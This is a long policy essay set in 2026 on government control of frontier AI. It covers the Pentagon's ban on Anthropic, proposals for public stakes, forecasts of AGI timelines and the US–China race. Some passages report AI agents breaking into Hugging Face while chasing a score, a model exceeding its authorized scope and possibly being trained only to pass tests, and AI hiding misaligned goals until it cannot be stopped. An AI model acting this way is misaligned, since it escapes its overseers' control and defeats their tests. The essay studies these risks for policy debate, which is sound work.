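Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. It was also the first frontier company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company ruled out using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's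 Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), citing a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th.

Officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply. On 3 March, Hegseth instead declared that using Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in its work. Either measure would have punished Anthropic for the same refusal, but the two are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as essential to the armed forces and the second treats it as too risky to keep.

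OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days, so Hegseth could drop Anthropic without losing access to frontier AI. Employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic's two limits in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. During the dispute, Sam Altman remarked that AGI might be better as a government project. He didn't formally propose this, and OpenAI's June plan for federal oversight left the models in private hands.

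Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and on 27 August a federal court in California held that enforcing a contract in good faith was neither of these. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The other law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product works. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended on what the company did, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply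 Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling doesn't stop civilian agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic has challenged it.

After the Washington ruling, the government may be able to use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. This gives companies that want military contracts a reason to train fewer refusals into their models, even though such refusals are one of the few proposed checks on a leader with an army of obedient machines. Critics of a national project can also argue that a department that punished an outside supplier for refusing would be unlikely to let a project under its own command refuse.

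Supporters of state control can answer that elected officials should decide how the country fights, and that voters didn't choose Anthropic's chief executive. The courts didn't settle that dispute and ruled only on what the government may do as a customer. It could stop buying Claude, but it gained no say in how Anthropic trains its models for everyone else. The company also didn't decline as it does in jhallard's scenario. In mid-November, it held the biggest initial public offering in history, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

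### Public stakes, for wealth or for safety

In early June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent public stake in AI companies. Days later, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes this partly to pressure from Trump's own supporters. Steve Bannon's programme had been attacking AI companies over copyright, lost jobs and the power of a few unelected technologists.

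Masnick (2026) writes in *nationalizing* that by July, Trump was planning to discuss government stakes in AI companies with their leaders, and OpenAI was reportedly considering giving up 5 percent. Masnick thinks nationalizing industries is a terrible idea, whichever party proposes it. Anthropic, which was still suing the government, is not known to have offered shares.

Most of this argument was about who should profit from AI. Kim, in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, describes two kinds of public share. Non-voting shares would pass some of the profits to citizens, while golden shares would let the government veto decisions that threaten public safety. The table compares the two for a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion. The third column assumes that a safety pause cuts the company's value by a tenth.

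| What the government holds | Value | Its loss from a pause | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, without votes | $50 billion | $5 billion | No |
| 50 percent, with votes | $500 billion | $50 billion | Only indirectly, through its influence over the board |
| A golden share | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Yes, if the veto covers training |
| No shares, but a power to license training | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

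The 5 percent stake is worth about $150 for each American and gives the government no way to delay a dangerous model. The 50 percent stake gives it influence but also a reason not to use it, because every pause would cost the public money. With exactly half the votes, the government could block a shareholder resolution but couldn't pass one alone. The options in the last two rows give it more control over safety with less of a conflict of interest. This may be why none of the safety organizations in the debate has made a public stake its main proposal. Someone who wants to share the wealth could support both the option in the first row and a licensing law.

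The R Street Institute opposed all of these proposals, whether the aim was safety or shared wealth. Adam Thierer's article, published three days after Trump's remarks, relies on the long history of such calls. That history is a fair warning against panic, but it doesn't show that the calls are always wrong. Governments control nuclear weapons, for example, and few free-market writers would transfer that control to a private company.

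The administration was also moving towards something closer to licensing. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that a proposed system for vetting models unsettled an industry that had bet on Trump's hands-off approach, and that some in the industry began to miss Biden-style regulation.

Amodei also called for stronger policies that month, saying that the existing ones weren't enough. He wrote that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had until then concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls and data about jobs because these had "felt like all that was possible". AI's most radical effects had not yet appeared at the time, he explained, so it had been hard to persuade politicians or to design anything stronger.

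### The July letter and the case for national laboratories

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and two months later Amodei published an essay with almost the same title. The letter was about the speed of AI development, which a government can regulate without owning the companies. By the autumn, some employees wanted to go further. Just before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A later Axios article, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), reported that Amodei had confirmed some of this.

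In August, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders, who doubt that AGI is coming at all, proposed outright nationalization in the Guardian. They argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies may never make lasting profits, because frontier models are expensive to train and lose most of their value within months. Competitors' models perform much the same, which keeps prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

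If investors gave up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders would have the government take them over and split each in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress, and the data centres would run like public utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. One laboratory would need fewer training runs than two competitors, and Congress could limit each run according to its costs and benefits to the public.

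This resembles the safety case for a merger, because both would end a wasteful race. But Schneier and Sanders call the goal of replacing people with AGI "fanciful" and "anti-social", and want their laboratories to make AI more useful instead, so they don't discuss who would control a superintelligence or how China would react to the takeover. They also propose civil service pay, and accept that researchers could leave for any private companies that still paid more. If those companies were still building AGI, the policy would send them the country's best researchers.

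Schneier's readers were mostly hostile to his plan. One expected the current administration to use the laboratories for authoritarian control. Another, Winter, found the plan sensible in principle but saw no sign that this government would do anything for the common good. A third thought that a government with a $1.9 trillion deficit did not need to step in, since someone would buy the pieces of a bankrupt AI company. Those pieces would include its model weights, which should worry safety researchers. A government might reasonably want to stop the weights from being sold to the highest bidder even if it did not want to run a laboratory.

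By November, when investors bought so many of Anthropic's shares, the condition that Schneier and Sanders set looked further from being met. The left-wing case for nationalization doesn't depend on failure. At the end of October, Spencer Ackerman attacked Anthropic for suggesting that regulators should block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50, which is uncharitable, because the number is a threshold for government action and a company could still be liable for smaller disasters. But he is right to notice that Anthropic itself suggested the number.

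### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that in mid-September, after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump dismissed the idea of new rules and said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". Two weeks later he invited the companies to lunch, and on 29 September he and leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic four days after the government won against the company in the appeals court.

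The signatories agreed to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what their models can do and how they behave. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that signing was voluntary and that the Accord seems to have no legal force. Trump described the Accord as industry self-regulation and ruled out federal regulation. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed, though the order gives nobody any power over the technology.

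On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Its members include Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance. The outside participants include David Sacks, who had warned in June against fusing corporations with government, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names no alignment researchers.

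The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and recommend what the federal government should do, which makes the report due on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. According to Hindustan Times, its charter raises the possibility of legally requiring AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force used its first meeting to ask the president's science advisers to study three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third is the closest the administration had come to addressing loss of control.

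Clayton had already ruled out a pause on 30 September, saying it would be a mistake to back away while other countries went ahead and that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with the harms. He compared AI to aviation, where the government had promoted both the industry and its safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Max Tegmark and Amodei also like the comparison, but because aviation regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft, a power nobody yet has over AI models under the Accord.

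Two House Democrats, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, made similar complaints. Trahan said the Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Gottheimer questioned whether it would protect anyone or merely serve as publicity. Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits the prediction by Seth Herd, and by Cheng and Katzke, that security officials would lead and care most about staying ahead. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) quotes Clayton saying "the risk of not being first is high".

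### After the November elections

On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

The first proposals after the election would regulate AI companies without changing who owns them. Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Her version would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wanted the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. More than two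 dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

Democrats can't pass such laws alone while Trump opposes them. Even if all their senators agree, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. Bills attached to the annual defence budget are more likely to pass because Congress has to pass that budget anyway, and both parties wanted to use it for tighter limits on chip exports.

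Meanwhile, Trump determined who would run Nvidia, the world's leading maker of AI chips, without using any law. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive on 12 November, as the board investigated whether a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. On 17 November, the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate him, and within six days they did. Five Democratic senators demanded to know why the president had intervened, and nobody claimed that the intervention made AI safer. The government owned no controlling stake in Nvidia and issued no public order that a court could review, which is the kind of informal control Herd expected over AGI.

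### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. He added that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement.

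According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. It would in any case do little about the dangers that concern most people in this debate, because it covers the use of AI in war and not its development. A company could start an intelligence explosion without any military operation. The agreement might still help with one of these dangers, since Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would push states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, agreed with the principle but warned that commanders under pressure might follow the machine's recommendation unless somebody defined which decisions a human must make.

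Three days after the summit, Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay. In 2025, he had co-written the proposal to deter superintelligence projects with threats of sabotage. He now wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they were, and that researchers would have to leave the "default path" to avoid handing society over to AI. Representative Ansari reposted the essay with her call for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, and said Congress couldn't wait until 2027.

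### What the companies asked for, and who was unconvinced

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, several companies asked for limits within hours of one another. Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block training as well as releases. In September, he had hoped that companies would agree on much of this among themselves, with help from governments, but he now wanted a law because, he said, only a law could bind every company. He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

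He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Suppose a company releases a new model every four months and immediately uses it to develop the next. If research stopped completely during a 90-day wait, each generation would take about seven months. In practice, the company would continue its research with the previous model, so the delay would be shorter. The delay would grow as AI did more of the research, because each new model would then speed up the work more.

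Altman moved further than Amodei on limiting AI capabilities. OpenAI's June plan would have let a federal agency test models but not block them. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with companies proving their safeguards before each new step. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. This was a significant concession from a company that had long treated alignment as the main problem. Their proposal leaves open who would set the limits and whether governments would have to obey them in their own projects.

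Sacks accused Amodei of trying to capture the regulators. He argued that large companies with one family of models can afford audits and risk assessments, but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. A rule that applied only above a high threshold of computing power would address most of this objection. It would also exempt the small, downloadable models that have long worried safety advocates because anyone can remove their safeguards.

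Zvi Mowshowitz supported much of the plan without changing his mind about Anthropic. He thought companies could technically comply with a risk assessment law without learning anything. He also thought embedded evaluators were not getting the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised, partly because the companies wanted to protect trade secrets. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz saw no explanation for that belief. He wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it, which would remove the danger of falling behind a rival and leave only his other two reasons.

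## Timelines and alignment difficulty: how they separate the camps

The answer to Mowshowitz's question to Amodei depends on how soon AI will do AI research by itself and how long it would take to make such a system safe, and nobody knows either. People often trace the disagreement over nationalization to different beliefs about these two things. If that is right, anyone who knows when a researcher expects AGI and how hard they think alignment is should be able to guess which arrangement that researcher prefers.

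### Why a short timeline cuts both ways

A short timeline makes a lead more valuable. Suppose an American company is 6 months ahead of its Chinese rival when AI doubles the speed of the company's research but not the rival's. After another 6 months, the company has made 12 months' worth of progress at the rival's pace, so its lead has grown to 12 months. It could now pause for 6 months and stay ahead, whereas the same pause at the start would have used up its whole lead.

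This works only if the rival can't copy the results. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that if companies build a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model weights. Aschenbrenner sees the risk of such theft as a reason to bring in the state at once.

But the same short timeline leaves little time to set anything up. The American atomic bomb effort and Intelsat each took about two years to get under way. If AI can automate AI research by mid-2027, a government that started in December 2026 would have about seven months. A merger begun that late could do harm, because researchers would be waiting for security clearances and moving to new sites just when they needed to watch their models most closely.

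Lifland and colleagues therefore want the whole industry to pause before governments negotiate a treaty. A successful pause would allow time for those negotiations. It would also allow time to set up a well-designed national project, though that isn't why they want a pause.

A long timeline makes every institution easier to build and less urgent. If AGI is 20 years away, Congress can pass ordinary laws and correct its mistakes, and states can try out inspections before much depends on them.

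### What forecasters expected in 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than two decades, partly because they concern different milestones. Kokotajlo gave his in a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In February, the organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts from a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests.

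| Who | When asked | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | July | AI fully automates AI research | Even chance by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November | A company would rather keep its AI researchers than the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Summit attendees | February | AI can do more than 90 percent of 2025's jobs better and more cheaply than people | Median 2033 |
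| Superforecasters | April–May | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The second and fourth rows are consistent because the Summit's definition covers the work of barbers and builders, so slow progress in robotics could delay meeting it for years after AI had taken over AI research. One attendee would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. The date of automated AI research matters more for the argument about leads and treaties, because an intelligence explosion could begin then.

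Half of the Summit's attendees gave dates for AGI between 2031 and 2036, and 22 percent thought it at least as likely as not that AGI would arrive by 2030. This is a selected group, since someone who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to work on existential risk. One critic estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking in the field. The survey is still useful here because its respondents are the sort of people who argue about nationalization.

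The AI Futures Project's timelines changed a lot during the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75 percent. By November, the team thought that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

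The main reason was an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded on 5 November that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in earlier years. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then projected the trend in several ways. Projections based on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, while those based on estimates of how much faster AI made human researchers gave mid-2028. The team's own model, restricted to cases that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

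Even under the most aggressive version of that model, such a large speed-up by November had less than a 4 percent chance. A surprise of this size can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. If a real speed-up had a 4 percent chance beforehand, and METR was ten times as likely to report one if it was real as if it was not, the report raises that chance to only about 29 percent. Reaching 50 percent would require METR to be 24 times as likely. People who never trusted the model could reasonably raise their estimates more, and Lifland and colleagues also had other evidence.

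Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI soon published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam writes that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, while real work is messier.

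Both findings could be right if Anthropic is ahead or if tests overstate what AI contributes to research. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, which seems a sensible reading of mixed evidence. He also warns against any plan that depends on whether the crucial events happen in 2027. A national project that needed three years of construction would fail if they happened that year.

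### Was Aschenbrenner right about the government?

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to become "somber" around 2026 or 2027, according to the prediction market question *“Manhattan Project” for AGI before 2029?*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" to follow by 2027 or 2028, according to the summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

The alarm came more or less on time, though more clearly in Congress and at the companies than in the White House, but the project has not begun. Trump's Super Intelligence Force was to consult AI companies, consumers and even religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), but it doesn't build anything. On 5 November, the Justice Department created a task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraud. Engadget's *DOJ just launched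 something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying then that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", which is a promise to leave the work with private companies.

Aschenbrenner's prediction has until the end of 2028 to come true. In an undated copy of a prediction market, traders gave a 35 percent chance that a project would meet a list of strict conditions, such as moving the core research team to a secure site. His own phrase, "some form of", could include a consortium or a very large defence contract, so people may disagree about whether he was right.

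He could also be right about when the project would begin but wrong about what it could do. He expected it to begin before an intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029. If the AI Futures Project's new forecast is correct, a project that began in 2028 would start after the intelligence explosion.

### How long would alignment take?

Who could secure enough time for safety work depends on how much time the work needs. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) matches plans to different amounts of time. A leading company might have 2 to 9 months to spend on safety, a determined US government might secure 1 to 3 years, and strong international cooperation might allow 10 years. The table sorts people by how hard they think alignment is.

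| Difficulty | Position it supports | Who holds a view close to this |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable in months, with a modest delay | Spend a company's or country's lead | Aschenbrenner |
| Solvable only over many years | A verified slowdown agreed with China | Kokotajlo and Lifland |
| Not solvable with present methods | A halt, whoever owns the developers | Yudkowsky, Barnett and Scher, and Tegmark for AGI |

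Amodei falls between the first two rows, since he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A national project would help most in that middle range, because a careful company might manage the work alone if it takes four months, and no country's lead is long enough for work that takes eight years.

As a rough illustration, suppose the work takes between one month and 30 years, and is as likely to take 1 to 10 months as 10 to 100. The luckiest company's 9-month lead would then be enough 37 percent of the time, a government's 3-year lead 61 percent, and a 10-year deal 81 percent. On these invented odds, the government adds 24 percentage points to the company's chance of having enough time, and a deal adds another 20. But Kokotajlo thinks a country still racing China can't slow down by more than a few months. If he's right, a government could gain hardly more time than a company,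 and most of the safety benefit of nationalization disappears.

Kokotajlo gives three reasons for expecting alignment to take longer than a few months. A capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer had to, so tests wouldn't reveal every failure. Developers may have to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence. And making AI safe takes extra time and computing power.

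Repeated stops to fix problems could use up a lead on their own. If there were five generations of models between today's systems and superintelligence, and each had an even chance of a problem that takes four months to fix, the average total delay would be 10 months. A six-month lead would cover the delays only 19 percent of the time, while a 12-month lead would cover them 81 percent of the time. These figures leave out problems that nobody notices.

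Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment even in a decade. He believes a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, might solve it in a few years. These AIs would have to be honest, so his plan depends on people first aligning expert-level AI well enough to trust its help with the rest. MIRI's researchers doubt that this intermediate step exists, and this disagreement is much of what separates supporters of an agreed slowdown from supporters of an immediate halt.

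### The evidence from 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is the clearest evidence that current training can go badly wrong. Kokotajlo regards the incident as a real loss of control, and notes that researchers had already seen each element of it separately.

Still, the agents seem to have pursued a high score rather than a long-term plan to take power, and people caught them. Researchers who think alignment takes months can treat the incident as a fault that better training and isolation will fix, while those who think it takes years will worry about a more capable system that behaves perfectly until nobody can stop it. The incident makes it hard to argue that no delay is needed, but it is less useful for deciding whether the delay should be six months or ten years.

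OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is similarly ambiguous. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says the company dropped a planned October release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope. The tests caught the problem, and OpenAI acted on them despite heavy commercial pressure. But the same kind of problem had appeared in a newer model two months after the break-in. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. It is unclear from the release whether OpenAI had removed the cause or only trained the model to pass the tests.

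The main evidence on the hopeful side comes from Anthropic, which rated the risk from Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September, as low and has reported results from using its models to automate alignment research. The low rating is reassuring about that model, though it comes from the company that sells it, and it doesn't show that the same methods will work on a system that does AI research better than people. A model that is safe to use today can also shorten the time left to make its successors safe. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in the Opus 5.5 system card that AI was speeding up progress at least 1.5 times. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

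Automated alignment research could matter more, because success would let developers do years of work in months. That would strengthen the case for using a lead over rivals to work on alignment and weaken the case for a decade-long treaty. Its results so far are better evidence about problems that researchers can score than about hidden goals, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Summit attendees disagreed over whether automated alignment research was a strategy or only a hope, and over whether current models were seriously misaligned.

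The dispute had sharpened by late November. Critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand power to AI systems, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, replied that the company had no plan. Amodei answered the critics at length. Anyone who relies on AI to solve alignment must eventually decide how far to trust its answers, and a government project would face the same decision.

### Equal timelines, opposite conclusions

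Beliefs about timelines and alignment difficulty rule out some positions. Someone who thinks present methods can't align a superintelligence has no reason to want the government to build one with those methods, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 can't rely on a treaty that takes until 2030. But many positions remain, and people with similar beliefs choose different ones.

Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Kokotajlo in July 2026 gave almost the same dates, but they want different policies. Aschenbrenner wants an American project that stays ahead of China, while Kokotajlo wants the US government to regulate American companies and make a deal with China.

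Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, has an even shorter timeline. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano warned AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Anthropic had also predicted powerful AI by early 2027, a forecast that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called unlikely. Yet Amodei rejects a pause and wants companies to keep building at a slower pace.

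Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the next two years may be the most important ever for AI. He concludes that Congress should pass what it can now, including tighter export controls, whistleblower protections, a requirement that companies secure model weights against theft before training more powerful models, and perhaps kill switches. These measures are modest for such a short timeline, and he chose them largely because they could survive a presidential veto.

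Researchers' views on alignment difficulty are no better than their timelines at predicting where they stand on nationalization. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent but still lean against a national project because they worry about concentration of power. Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to turn against people under current conditions, but he would let it advance to the level of human experts before stopping, while Yudkowsky would stop now.

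The two beliefs are also only weakly related. Summit attendees gave a median 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. Those with shorter timelines tended to see more risk, but the correlation was −0.25, which means differences in timelines account for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. Attendees with shorter timelines also leaned towards spending more on addressing misaligned AI, while those with longer timelines leaned towards spending less.

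Beliefs about timelines and alignment difficulty may separate safety researchers from other AI experts more than from one another. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 on the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Safety researchers averaged 1.9 and academics 3.2 on the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and Field didn't ask who should build AGI.

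Schneier and Sanders doubt that AGI is coming but still want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon the companies. Among people who do expect AGI soon, views on nationalization depend heavily on what they think other governments would do. Aschenbrenner expects states to cheat on a treaty and win, while Kokotajlo thinks inspectors could make cheating fail. They could agree on when AGI will arrive and how hard alignment is, and still disagree about whether cheating would succeed.

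## The US–China race and trust in governments: how they separate the camps

Whether cheating would succeed depends partly on how far behind the cheater started and how fast it could catch up. "The race with China" involves several separate claims, though people often treat it as a single fact. Someone can think that Chinese companies are close behind without thinking that Beijing wants superintelligence, or that an American project would make it hurry. The size of the gap limits how long American developers could pause. Beijing's aims affect whether China would use the pause to overtake them, and its reaction to a national project affects whether the project would gain any time.

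### How close Chinese developers are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and every model at the top of it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, adds about two months to this average because American companies often keep their best models to themselves, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

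The gap looks tiny in other figures. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) put it at 2.7 percent in April, citing Stanford's AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. These numbers are compatible with Epoch's, because a few points on a test can separate models released many months apart. The percentages also depend heavily on the choice of tests. By late November, the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Measuring the gap in months is more useful here, because a pause uses up time.

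Chinese companies would probably be further behind if they couldn't learn from American ones. ChinaTalk reports that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which researchers at the Institute for Progress think should give them a 13-month lead. They estimate that China makes up half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese companies also gain by waiting, because they can buy training data for much less once it is a few months old and copy methods that others have already paid to test.

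Developing AI models became harder for Chinese companies in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* describes a new American rule that restricts their access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Anonymous sources said Z.AI had already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. They also said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. One source said Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

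Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Sacks's range fits Epoch's average, so people who want to slow down can accept his number, but they need to show that each month of delay wouldn't shorten the lead by a month. If it did, the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner imagined would leave the United States only zero to three months ahead.

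### What a slowdown or safety rules would cost

ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. Limits on computing power would also shorten the lead less than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power provides a 13-month lead, each of its four doublings provides a little over three months, so American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead.

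The argument is weaker for a complete pause. The distillation estimate describes how much of the gap China closes, not how fast China would advance if American developers stopped. Chinese developers could keep learning from the best existing American models until they had matched them. Holding back releases protects the lead better, but ChinaTalk accepts that this doesn't slow capabilities progress.

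Scott Alexander argued for milder rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. He considered laws that make large developers publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He guessed that the tests would cost $25 million for a model that might cost $25 billion or more to train. People at AI companies told him that delay and extra staff would bring the total to about 1 percent of training costs, and he added another 1 percent for outside audits and chip tracking. At 2 percent, a developer that could have trained a model 10 times as big as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as big.

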